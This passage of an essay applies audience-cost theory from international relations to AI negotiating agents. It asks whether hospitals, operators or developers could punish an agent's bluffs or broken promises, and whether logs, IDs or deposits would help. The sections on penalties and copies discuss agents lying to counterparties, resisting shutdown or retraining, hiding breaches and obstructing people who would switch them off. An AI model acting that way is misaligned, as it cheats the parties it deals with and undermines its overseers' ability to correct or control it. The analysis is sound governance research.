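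Slantchev also uses the German side of the Agadir crisis against Trachtenberg. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats, and his government then suffered heavy political damage for a settlement that looked humiliating. This is the punishment that Fearon's model assumes, but the risk of it didn't win Germany a good settlement.

Slantchev's main complaint is that Trachtenberg's claims contradict each other. Trachtenberg says that leaders avoid clear public threats because they don't want public opinion to constrain them, but also that opponents take no notice when leaders do commit themselves publicly. Slantchev asks why opponents would ignore these commitments if they bind, and why leaders would avoid them if they don't.

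Both claims can be true if a leader can see the penalty and his opponent can't. Nehru knew what the Indian parliament would tolerate, but according to research that Snyder and Borghard cite, Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press as evidence of what the Indian government wanted. A penalty that only the sender can see restricts the sender without persuading the opponent, so the sender has good reason to avoid it. The same would be true of an AI agent if its principal would punish a bluff but the counterparty knew nothing about the principal.

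Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the sceptics' doubts about the theory but argue that tracing the course of a crisis is much less effective at detecting audience costs than Trachtenberg believes. One difficulty is that a leader who decides against making a threat may leave no record of why.

Slantchev accepts that other factors explain many crises better, and he doubts that real penalties often grow large enough to make war preferable to retreat. He defends only the logic of Fearon's model, which does not specify where the penalty comes from. If the sceptics are right about voters, that is a reason to doubt that presidents can tie their hands with speeches, but not that a deposit would bind a purchasing agent.

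### Democracies, autocracies and alliances

Statistical studies avoid the search for motives by comparing governments that should face large penalties with governments that should face small ones. Early work used democracy as the dividing line. Jessica Weeks challenged this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that a leader faces an audience cost when three conditions hold:

- Some domestic group is able and willing to act together to punish the leader.
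- That group thinks worse of a leader who threatens and retreats than of one who never made the threat.
- Foreign governments can see that the punishment is possible.

None of these conditions requires an election. A ruling party's senior members can meet them and can remove a leader, as the Soviet leadership did with Khrushchev in 1964. Weeks tested the idea on militarised disputes by measuring how often the challenged state responded with military action, since fewer responses would suggest more credible challenges. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The autocracies that did worse included those built around one leader, whose supporters may depend on him too much to punish him.

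In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that the standard databases of disputes and crises, on which this debate had relied, contain few threats of any kind. A border clash or the seizure of a fishing boat can count as a dispute even if no leader has threatened anything. The databases also record how a dispute ended rather than whether the target gave in to a threat. Downes and Sechser instead used a collection of demands backed by military threats, covering 1918 to 2001, and found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states.

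This result counts against a democratic advantage but not necessarily against audience costs. If Weeks is right that many autocrats face these costs too, democracies and autocracies should have similar success rates. The rates would also be similar if neither kind of leader faced a meaningful penalty.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) tries to avoid this problem by estimating a separate audience cost for each country, without assuming that democracies have larger ones. It finds that a free press, rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries all affect how large these costs are. A country whose audience cost rises starts more disputes, because it expects its opponent to back down. But larger audience costs everywhere would mean more peace, because states would be less willing to start disputes with opponents who could commit themselves. These estimates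 assume that leaders behave as the model describes, so they can't show that the mechanism exists.

Coding decisions can also change a result when there are few cases. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that American threats lost credibility as force became less costly for the United States to use. She finds that 6 of 11 threats succeeded during the Cold War (55%) and 2 of 8 succeeded afterwards (25%). In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes. One is the withdrawal of Syrian tanks from Jordan in 1970 after American ships moved into the Mediterranean, which he attributes to mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance. If all three count as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

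Two studies suggest that tied hands work better than sunk costs. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared two ways a nuclear power can show that it will defend an ally: signing a formal alliance, which puts its reputation at stake, and stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory, which costs money whatever happens. States allied with a nuclear power were less likely to face attack, but stationing weapons on their territory gave no detectable extra protection. Post (2014), in *Strength in Signals*, found a similar pattern in a dataset of land, naval and air demonstrations of force. Targets complied more often when a demonstration included some element of tied hands, but spending more on it did not change the outcome.

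Neither comparison is an experiment. Nuclear powers may station weapons where an attack is most likely, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are. An alliance may also deter for reasons other than tied hands. Reiter argues that every alliance since 1945 contains language that lets its members stay out of a war, and that alliances matter because they allow armies to plan and train together in peacetime. If he is right, the statistics can show that alliances deter, but not that reputation is the reason.

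### Where the surveys and the crises disagree

Leaders can often excuse a retreat, both in history and in the survey experiments. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after discovering that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Similarly, the president in the surveys lost less approval for backing down when he cited new information.

Researchers disagree about whether voters care about consistency for its own sake. Tomz found that survey respondents penalized inconsistency even after he accounted for their views on policy, while Snyder and Borghard found no dovish public that punished a leader for it. Snyder and Borghard suspect that surveys draw attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do.

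Tomz's respondents also read about a kind of threat that real leaders seldom make, in which a president says plainly that he will use force. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that committed a government to something it was not already committed to. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common. The surveys may therefore correctly measure the penalty for a kind of threat that leaders mostly avoid. Suez doesn't fit this explanation well, because the ultimatum was explicit and no penalty followed, but one case in which the leader had a good excuse can't settle the matter.

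Reiter argues that leaders prefer vague, less credible threats to binding ones because they want to be able to avoid a war that turns out to be a mistake. He limits the argument to war and expects people to bind themselves more readily when less is at stake. An AI purchasing agent that commits itself to the wrong price loses a contract, so the historical shortage of binding threats is weak evidence about what such agents, or their operators, would choose.

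### A machine that nobody announced

Perimeter, the Soviet system known in the West as the Dead Hand, is the nearest historical case to a threat without an audience. Blair (2014) contrasts it with American practice. Secret American studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leaders of the United States and destroy their means of ordering a launch, and successive presidents gave some generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions. Soviet leaders dug deep command bunkers and built an apparatus to automate retaliation rather than hand over launch authority in advance.

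According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, if the system detected signs of a nuclear attack, it tested its links to the General Staff, the military high command. If the links were active, it did nothing. If it got no response, it bypassed the normal procedure for ordering a launch and left the decision to launch to a relatively junior officer in a bunker.

RAND, an American research institute, calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without real-time orders from national leaders. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, says that neither the Soviet Union nor any other state has given a computer the power to go to war. The two descriptions are compatible if the officer in the bunker, rather than a national leader or a computer, made the final decision.

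The Soviet government did not announce its Perimeter retaliation system to its adversaries during the Cold War, so the system could commit the Soviet Union to retaliate but could not signal that commitment. Suppose an attacker would strike only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 50%. It puts the chance at 20% if it doesn't know of such a system, but would put it at 90% and hold back if it did. If the system exists but is secret, the attacker still estimates 20%, strikes, and probably suffers retaliation. Silence could even lower its estimate, since it might expect a government with such a system to announce it.

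Secrecy makes more sense if the machine was meant to keep Soviet leaders from firing at the first alarm. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to rush, whether or not Washington knew about it. But Blair notes that the Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning, so its leaders still had to decide quickly.

Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments show what an automated threat might do once the target knows about it, and Perimeter did not meet that condition.

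An operator could make the same mistake with a purchasing agent. Suppose the first hospital has no other offer, and its operator sets the agent to reject anything below $70,000 but cannot prove this to the second hospital. The second hospital assumes the agent is bluffing and holds out for an even split. The agent walks away, and each hospital loses the $50,000 that an even split would have given it. If the second hospital had been able to see the setting and had known that nobody would change it, it would have done better to accept $30,000.

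## Whether principals, operators or developers could play the part of a public

Audiences other than voters can also punish a retreat. Fearon counted kings, rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that leaders have faced. An AI agent has a principal, an operator and a developer, and any of them might punish it for backing down, as a public punishes a president.

### Five conditions

Weeks's three conditions concern whether a domestic group can punish a leader's retreat, whether it wants to, and whether foreign governments can see this. Two further things usually go without saying for a head of government. The group learns of both the threat and the retreat, and the leader who made the threat is still around to suffer for it. Neither is certain with an AI agent. An audience can therefore back an agent's word only if all of these hold:

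1. The audience sees both the threat or promise and the failure to carry it out.
2. It wants to punish that failure.
3. Its punishment reaches something the sender values.
4. The counterparty knows all this when it decides whether to believe the sender.
5. The sender is still there to be punished.

The country estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fit this list, since a free press helps an audience see a leader's retreat and rules for removing the leader help it punish that retreat. A penalty deters much less when the conditions hold only some of the time. If an audience notices half of broken promises and punishes half of those it notices, a penalty of $100,000 deters no more than a certain penalty of $25,000.

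### The hospital in the place of the voters

A hospital that uses a purchasing agent is in the position of the voters, because the agent acts on the hospital's behalf as a president acts on behalf of citizens. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines this relationship using the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency. Principal-agent problems arise because the party doing the work has different aims from the party it works for, or knows more. The common law of agency is the set of rules judges have developed for people who act on behalf of others.

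Both traditions focus mainly on protecting the principal. A human purchasing agent owes the buyer a duty of loyalty, so he may not help the seller, compete with the buyer or use the buyer's confidential information for anyone else. According to a textbook that Kolt quotes, an agent should also be honest with outsiders. But the principal usually supervises the agent and may have profited from any dishonesty toward outsiders.

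In the glove negotiation, each hospital is $50,000 better off if its own agent breaks its word, the first by dropping a threat and the second by keeping the other's share of the rebate. Neither hospital has an obvious reason to object. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect customers to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act faithfully on them, but an agent with all those qualities could still cheat the other side.

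Voters can also gain when their leader cheats an adversary, yet survey respondents penalised leaders who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. But a voter loses nothing by telling a pollster that the president behaved badly, and receives only a tiny share of whatever the country gained. The second hospital received the whole $50,000, and punishing the agent that earned it might mean giving that agent up.

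A hospital might share voters' concerns about reputation and competence. Its reputation matters if it expects to negotiate again. But if being believed is worth $2,000 per negotiation to the second hospital, as it was to the first, the second hospital gains by keeping the rebate unless more than 25 further negotiations are at stake. A bluff that nearly wrecked the talks might look like poor judgment, but a hospital could easily regard an agent that got away with the whole rebate as a good negotiator. Its managers might still be ashamed of having cheated another hospital, and their shame is a better reason to hope for punishment than their financial interest.

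The hospital may not notice the broken promise. It uses an agent so that it doesn't have to negotiate, and it may see only the final price. Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to keep detailed records of what they do, which human agents rarely do. But the agents may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to check those records. AI systems that check the records instead can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

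Shahidi and colleagues note that some principals use an intermediary to obscure their identity. This puts the counterparty in an even worse position, because the second hospital can't rely on punishment by a principal whose name it doesn't know.

### The procurement firm and the developer

The operator can read every message its agent sends and can restrict or replace the agent within minutes. It also has other clients, which gives it a reason to care about honesty that a single hospital lacks.

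Suppose the procurement firm runs agents for 200 hospitals and keeps 5% of what it saves them. A lie that the other side believes gains one hospital $20,000 and the firm $1,000. If the lie is discovered and nobody trusts the firm's agents afterwards, each client loses an average of $2,000 in every later negotiation. The firm would then lose $20,000 in fees in one round of negotiations for all 200 clients. Even if the firm looks only one round ahead, a lie loses it money on average when the chance of discovery is above 5%.

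This works only if the firm did not order the lie and counterparties know that the same firm runs all those agents. An operator that tells its agent to bluff is the sender of the threat, so, like a president, it cannot be its own audience.

The developer is furthest from the negotiation. Some firms that offer agents build the underlying model themselves, while others adapt another company's model. In the second case, the developer may never see the messages and is even less likely to see whether the hospital's bank sent the money.

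The developer's motive may nevertheless be the purest of the three. Kolt considers a negotiation in which one company developed both the buyer's agent and the seller's agent. The company gains nothing when one of its customers cheats another, and it may lose the customer who was cheated, so it has reason to want both sides to keep their promises. Competition weakens this motive, because an operator that wants its agent to bluff can switch to a developer whose model bluffs more readily.

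The three candidates compare as follows:

| Condition | Principal (the hospital) | Operator (the procurement firm) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees the word given and broken** | Sometimes, but often sees only the price | Usually | Rarely |
| **Wants to punish** | Doubtful, because it usually gains | Yes, if a lie would cost it other clients | Yes, if its customers are on both sides |
| **Can reach something the agent values** | Can dismiss the agent, which may not matter to it | Can remove its permissions or replace it, with the same doubt | Can retrain the model or cut off the operator |
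| **Counterparty knows this** | Not if the principal is anonymous | Only if it knows who runs the agent | Only if it knows which model it faces |
| **Agent is still there** | Not if the hospital has changed operators | Not if the firm has changed the model or instructions | Not if the developer has withdrawn the model |

Principals, operators and developers each fail at least one of the five conditions. The operator comes closest because it sees what happens, can act on it and may have a business to protect. Telling the counterparty who the operator is would be easier than giving a hospital a motive to punish its agent for actions that benefit the hospital.

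### What a penalty means to an agent

The comparison with politicians is weakest when it comes to what the sender values. Fearon's theory requires only that a president wants to stay in office. Kolt sorts the usual penalties for a disloyal agent into dismissal, legal penalties such as fines, and informal ones such as disgrace, and finds that none transfers easily to AI. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to.

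An operator or developer can do four things to an agent that breaks its word, and they differ in how they might affect its choices:

- **Loss of permissions.** The operator might cut the agent's spending limit from $100,000 to $10,000. An agent that is trying to save its hospital money over a whole year would then save less, so it has a reason to avoid this. An agent that considers only the present deal has none.
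- **Shutdown.** This prevents the agent from doing any further work, so it matters for the same reason and to the same kind of agent. It can't deter an agent that is on its last task.
- **Replacement.** A politician minds losing office to someone equally able. An agent that aims only at the hospital's savings has no reason to mind if its successor would save as much.
- **Retraining.** The developer changes how the model behaves from then on. This deters an agent only if the agent acts to preserve its present aims. Retraining can still make later agents more honest, by giving them the kind of lying cost described earlier, but that is a change of character and not a penalty that the agent foresaw.

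It is unsettled whether current models act to avoid any of these. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing, and notes that some researchers expect resistance to shutdown to arise without anyone designing it. That tendency alone would not make an agent's promises credible. An agent could try to avoid shutdown by keeping its word, but also by hiding a breach or obstructing the people who want to switch it off. Keeping its word is the best course only if the other two are likely to fail.

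A developer could build an agent that values its own money or survival, so that penalties would work on it as they do on people. Kolt thinks this could backfire. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, observes that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. A purchasing agent that feared dismissal for a failed bluff might refuse a good compromise to stand by its threat, and the hospital would bear the loss. An agent that valued its freedom would also be harder to switch off.

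Political scientists would recognise the first of these problems, because audience costs can push a president into a war that his country would rather avoid. But the president's country gets more credible threats in exchange, whereas a hospital gets nothing unless the second hospital knows how the first hospital's agent responds to the prospect of dismissal. People know from long experience how much politicians want to keep their jobs, but they have no comparable knowledge of a particular model working under particular instructions.

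### Making the firm pay

The cost could instead fall on a firm that cares about money, and the firm could restrain its agent, so the agent wouldn't need to value anything. Kolt cites an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that companies that produce AI may be very sensitive to reputational damage and could train their systems to take it into account.

The counterparty then has to judge the firm's control over the agent instead of the agent's motives. That control can fail, and Kolt argues that AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, as when a customer service agent gives a wrong answer about an unfamiliar case. If the second hospital's agent sends the rebate to the wrong account, punishing the agent is pointless. Making the second hospital pay again would compensate the first and give the second a reason to test its agent before using it.

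When the agent is a person, contract law already binds the principal to many of the agent's promises. If a buyer promises something within the authority his employer gave him, the employer owes what he promised. The employer is generally also bound if its own conduct led the other side to believe that the buyer had the authority to make the promise. Without that second rule, an employer could secretly limit its buyer's authority and cite the limit whenever a promise became inconvenient.

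These rules don't automatically apply to software. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent must be a person, an organisation or some other entity with legal capacity. Kolt therefore draws principles from agency law without claiming that it applies directly to AI agents. Legal scholars have debated since the 1990s whether a program can make a binding contract. A court could avoid the issue by treating the program as the hospital's tool and the promise as the hospital's own.

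Kolt's proposals on liability concern harm to others, but part of the reasoning also applies to broken promises. An AI agent's actions involve several parties, each of which can blame the others. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the glove case, the hospital would owe the rebate because it has the money, and it might recover it from the procurement firm if the firm's settings caused the breach.

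Kolt also warns against reducing liability as an agent becomes more independent, since operators could then escape responsibility by failing to control their agents. If such a rule covered promises, a hospital could make generous offers through an agent it deliberately left unsupervised, then disown the offers it disliked.

A court is a limited substitute for a public because it usually awards only compensation for the loss a breach caused, and only when the breach can be proved. The first hospital would certainly notice a missing $50,000, but a promise to keep a price secret is harder to check. If breaking this promise gains the second hospital $50,000 and costs the first the same amount, but the first can prove only half of such breaches, then paying $50,000 for each proven breach still leaves the second hospital with an average gain of $25,000. The award would have to be $100,000 to remove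 that gain.

Liability can make an agent's promises believable but not its threats, because nobody can sue an agent for not walking out as it threatened. To make the threats believable too, the hospital would have to arrange a forfeit of its own, such as a deposit.

### Many copies and frequent updates

Fearon's leader is one person with one record, whereas an AI agent may be one of thousands that run on the same model, and researchers whom Kolt quotes point out that one platform can deal with billions of people. Such an agent can build a record much faster than a politician can, because a president may make only a few explicit threats in a career, while copies of a model could make 1,000 promises in a week. If they kept 970, a counterparty would have good evidence about the next promise, provided that the sum and the operator's instructions were similar.

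A single firm has little reason to protect such a shared record, but the developer has the strongest reason because it bears more of the combined damage.

Copies can also cheat at the same time. Reputation normally deters lying because a liar can gain from only one or a few lies before others find out. The procurement firm's agents could lie on behalf of all 200 hospitals on the same afternoon. If four-fifths of the hospitals had no other offer, the 160 lies would gain them $3.2 million, and the firm would keep $160,000. Losing everyone's trust would still cost the firm $20,000 a round. With so many clients, that loss was enough to make one lie unattractive, but lying to everyone at once would be profitable unless the firm expected more than eight further rounds.

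Updates cause a different difficulty. Fearon's 1994 model, in which the penalty for backing down grows, assumes that the same leader stays throughout. If an operator replaces the agent on the fifth day of a negotiation, the new version starts with no penalty unless someone holds it to what its predecessor said. This can happen without any type shift, because the new agent may have the same aims as the old one but no record of the promise.

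Regular updates also weaken the threat of dismissal. A penalty deters only by making the agent's future worse than it would otherwise be. If the operator replaces its agents at the end of every month anyway, an agent dismissed for breaking a promise on the 30th loses at most a day.

Governments have a partial answer to this problem. A treaty binds the state, so a new government that abandons one can't use the excuse that its predecessor signed it. A hospital could likewise accept responsibility for promises its agents make, whichever version made them. The counterparty would then be relying on an organisation that outlasts its software. But because the hospital would gain from a breach, someone outside it would need to enforce the promise.

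### The press as a punisher of developers

If developers are to restrain their models, someone must be able to punish the developers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the press could do this without help from government. In the paper's model, developers make either safe or unsafe products, and users decide whether to adopt them. Over time, members of each group copy strategies that earn more.

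A user can always adopt a developer's product, never adopt it, pay for a careful news outlet, or follow a careless free one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. In one version, a developer earns 0.4 per adoption, safety costs it 0.1, and the careful outlet is right nine times in ten. If every user follows that outlet, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 on average and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A safe developer still earns more than an unsafe one if only about a third of users follow the careful outlet, because the rest treat both alike.

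The users' incentives are less favourable. Suppose a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user and the careful outlet costs 0.1. Once every developer is safe, a reader gets 0.26 on average, while a user who adopts everything gets 0.4. Users therefore stop paying for news, unsafe developers exploit them, and the news becomes worth paying for again. In the simulations, safe development and trust often rose and fell in such cycles.

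The populations could also collapse. If every developer is unsafe, users do best to adopt nothing and read nothing, and no developer then gains by becoming safe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% ended in this state. In one setting, the populations kept cycling if half of developers were safe at the start but collapsed if only 45% were. Smaller simulated populations whose members occasionally tried a new strategy at random could escape from the collapsed state.

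In the model, the press failed as a punisher when its reports were too unreliable, or when investigation or safety cost too much. With the other values fixed, cooperation broke down once safety cost the developer more than about 0.25, or careful news cost the user more than about 0.35. These thresholds are a poor guide to real newspapers because the model leaves out biased outlets and users who hear several conflicting reports.

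Users in the model also have more reason to punish than the hospital using the purchasing agent would have in the glove negotiation. An unsafe product harms the person who uses it, so users who reject it are protecting themselves. A purchasing agent that breaks its promises harms the other hospital and benefits its own. An accurate newspaper report that a certain AI model cheats counterparties might even attract buyers. It would hurt the developer only if those counterparties also read it, recognised the AI model when they met it and refused to deal with it.

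## Whether public logs, lasting identities and deposits could make an agent's word costly to break

Counterparties can refuse to deal with an agent that has cheated only if they hear about the cheating and recognise the agent when they meet it again. A public log could help them hear about it, and a lasting identity could help them recognise the agent. A deposit doesn't depend on their refusal, because the principal loses money as soon as somebody establishes that its agent broke its word.

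### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that has been running since 2013, shows how such a record can work. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, which states that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority it trusts. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces the system to 2011, when hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The logs make such certificates visible in five steps:

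1. A website's owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate.
2. The authority sends a preliminary version to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
4. The website shows browsers the certificate with its timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the logs and tell website owners about certificates they didn't request.

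The same design could record an AI agent's promises. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in the specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the mechanism could log any kind of digital data.

Suppose a log holds seven promises. It runs each one through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The log then joins neighbouring hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single root hash is left:

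| Level | What each hash covers |
|---|---|
| **Root** | Promises 1 to 7 |
| **Second level** | 1 to 4; 5 to 7 |
| **Third level** | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6; 7 |
| **Bottom level** | Each promise separately |

If the log's keeper altered promise 3, that promise's hash would change, and so would the combined hashes for promises 3 and 4, for promises 1 to 4, and for the whole log. Anyone who had saved the old hash for the whole log, called the root, would notice.

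A hospital can confirm that promise 4 is in the log without reading the other six. It hashes promise 4 and gets three more hashes from the log, one for promise 3, one for promises 1 and 2 together, and one for promises 5 to 7 together. Combining the four hashes in order should give the root.

Outsiders can check in a similar way that the keeper has only added to the log. Someone who saved the root when the log held four promises already has the hash for promises 1 to 4. When the log reaches seven, the keeper supplies the hash for promises 5 to 7, and the two together should give the new root. They would not if the keeper had changed promise 2. The check stays short as the log grows. A single log holding all of the more than 2.5 billion certificates counted by Certificate Transparency would need at most 33 hashes.

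The keeper could still cheat by showing one version of the log to the first hospital and another to the second, since each version would pass both tests. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedy to other work. The hospitals could catch the keeper by comparing the roots they received. Because the keeper signs each root, two different roots for the same number of entries would prove that it had cheated.

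A log also can't show a promise that nobody submitted. Some browsers reject certificates that lack a log's timestamp, and the first hospital's agent could likewise ignore promises that lack one. The log doesn't show whether the agent kept its promises, either. A promise to pay $50,000 by Friday looks the same on Saturday whether or not the money arrived, unless the bank's confirmation goes into the log too.

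### From exposure to punishment

A log only lets the audience see a breach, which is the first of the five conditions for an audience to back an agent's word. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not themselves prevent wrongly issued certificates, and that what people do after finding one is "beyond the scope" of their specification. The punishment has to come from outside the log, as it did for Symantec, a large American security company that ran several certificate authorities.

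In 2015 Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations, including Google, without the owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found several more questionable certificates using public certificate logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 and to undergo outside audits.

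In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list drew attention to more faulty certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google decided that Chrome would stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old system in stages, ending around October 2018, and Symantec announced that it would sell the business.

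Google had a motive to punish Symantec because Symantec's improperly issued certificates endangered Google's site and users. It also had the means, because few website owners would pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects. A hospital that finds in a log that an agent broke a promise has the motive but can do little more than refuse to deal with that agent again. An online marketplace where many purchasing agents trade would have power closer to Google's, since it could exclude an agent from thousands of deals at once.

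Even the victim of a breach may not notice it in a public log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitoring service, but its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates of this kind. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review. It learned of the certificates from outsiders in September 2025, after mishandling two earlier reports. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it called the discovery lucky because most programs that use the service do not require certificates to be logged.

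Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a similar problem for its customers, who were monitoring more than 650,000 domains. The logs include every routine renewal, so customers can miss an important alert among the routine ones. Promises of payment should be easier to monitor, because a computer can match each promise with a payment and report only the unpaid ones. This method doesn't work for a promise to keep a price secret, because keeping the secret produces no record to match.

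### Names that are cheap to replace

A record of broken promises does little harm to an agent that can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) modelled this problem for the early internet. In each round, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

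If players must keep their names, they can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names for free, this no longer works, because a cheater can take a new name and be trusted as much as any newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats once, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

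A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, but established players sometimes cheat them, which makes starting again under a new name unattractive. If one player in ten leaves each round, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers therefore lose out because dishonest players can easily change their names.

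They found such dues in real markets. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people who traded cards for the game Magic expected a newcomer to send their cards first. A purchasing agent without a record might similarly have to pay before delivery or start with small orders. Their model favours advance payment because it at least benefits the established party, while small orders reduce the gains from trade for both sides.

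An entry fee for each new name would also discourage cheats, but a fee that poor players can afford may not deter rich ones. In one of their examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Cheating gains a player 1, so the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a rich player. A poor player can expect only about 10 from the whole game, so a fee that high would keep poor players out.

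Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent name in each community, such as a group of related forums. An intermediary would check that the person had no such name already and then certify the new one without seeing it. They compared this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so the signature marks the letter inside. The person would stay anonymous but keep the same reputation, and anyone who chose an ordinary, replaceable name would invite suspicion.

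An operator can start another copy of an agent whenever it likes, so each person or firm would have to be limited to one name. A hospital could then negotiate anonymously but could not abandon its record by taking a new name.

### What an agent's identifier would record

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a hash of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, a partial identifier for an agent, because every agent that starts from the same release shares it. Agents at two different hospitals would have the same hash if they ran on the same model. The paper prefers identifiers that cryptography can make unique without a central provider.

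Others have proposed records that identify more than the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests a unique identifier that links an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs it for users), with a card of further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance, which is roughly one conversation with one user, and compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines such IDs with records of who is accountable for the agent and what others certify about it.

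| Record | What it would hold | What a counterparty could learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent identifier and card** | The agent that acted, with its user, developer and deployer | Who might answer for a broken promise |
| **Instance ID** | Past incidents, test results, instructions and memory, and any instances that it created or that created it | How this agent, or related ones, have behaved |
| **Identity binding** | The person or company behind the agent, possibly held by an intermediary | Whom to sue, and whether it has met the same principal before |
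| **Certificate** | Claims about the agent's tools, its independence and its handling of confidential information | What an auditor or other party vouches for |

An instance ID would not last long enough to make a promise binding. If the second hospital's agent promises to share the rebate and its instance ends that evening, a bad record attached to the instance has no consequences for anyone. But Chan and colleagues would also allow incidents to be recorded against a user, or against every instance of a system. A record attached to the hospital would still apply if it switched to a new procurement firm.

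A counterparty also needs to know that the ID is genuine and belongs to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks, in which someone alters an ID on its way to the reader, forges one in another author's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can address the first two, and existing methods for tying a record to a particular output may help with the third. The reader must still trust whoever wrote the ID, because a procurement firm that wrote its own agents' incident histories could leave out their lies.

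An ID could even reveal an agent's instructions, which would let the second hospital see whether the first had told its agent to bluff. But it would also reveal the lowest share the first hospital would accept, which an honest negotiator has good reason to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each reader only the relevant part. For example, an auditor might keep the instructions private and confirm only that they contain no order to lie.

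The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity and logging schemes for agents as at an early stage, and said it was too soon to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

### Money that the agent's principal can lose

With a deposit, the principal gives money to a third party, who returns it if the agent keeps its word, so the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's memory or anger. In the deterrence example, a deposit of 6 that the defender forfeits by giving way has the same effect as an audience cost of 6. If the third party noticed only half of all retreats, the deposit would have to be 12.

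The second hospital would likewise need to deposit at least $50,000 to back its promise to pass on the rebate, or $100,000 if only half of such breaches would be detected. Replacing the agent would not release the deposit. Patell and Guest's escrow for a promise between states relies on the same idea.

A $100,000 deposit burdens even a hospital that means to keep its word, since the hospital loses interest and may need the cash elsewhere. The hospitals could avoid the problem by having the supplier pay the rebate to the third party, who would divide it. That removes the temptation, but it works only when what was promised can go through a third party.

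A deposit can also back a threat. Suppose the first hospital deposits $60,000 and forfeits it if its agent accepts less than $70,000. An even split would then leave the hospital $10,000 worse off than walking away, so the second hospital should accept $30,000.

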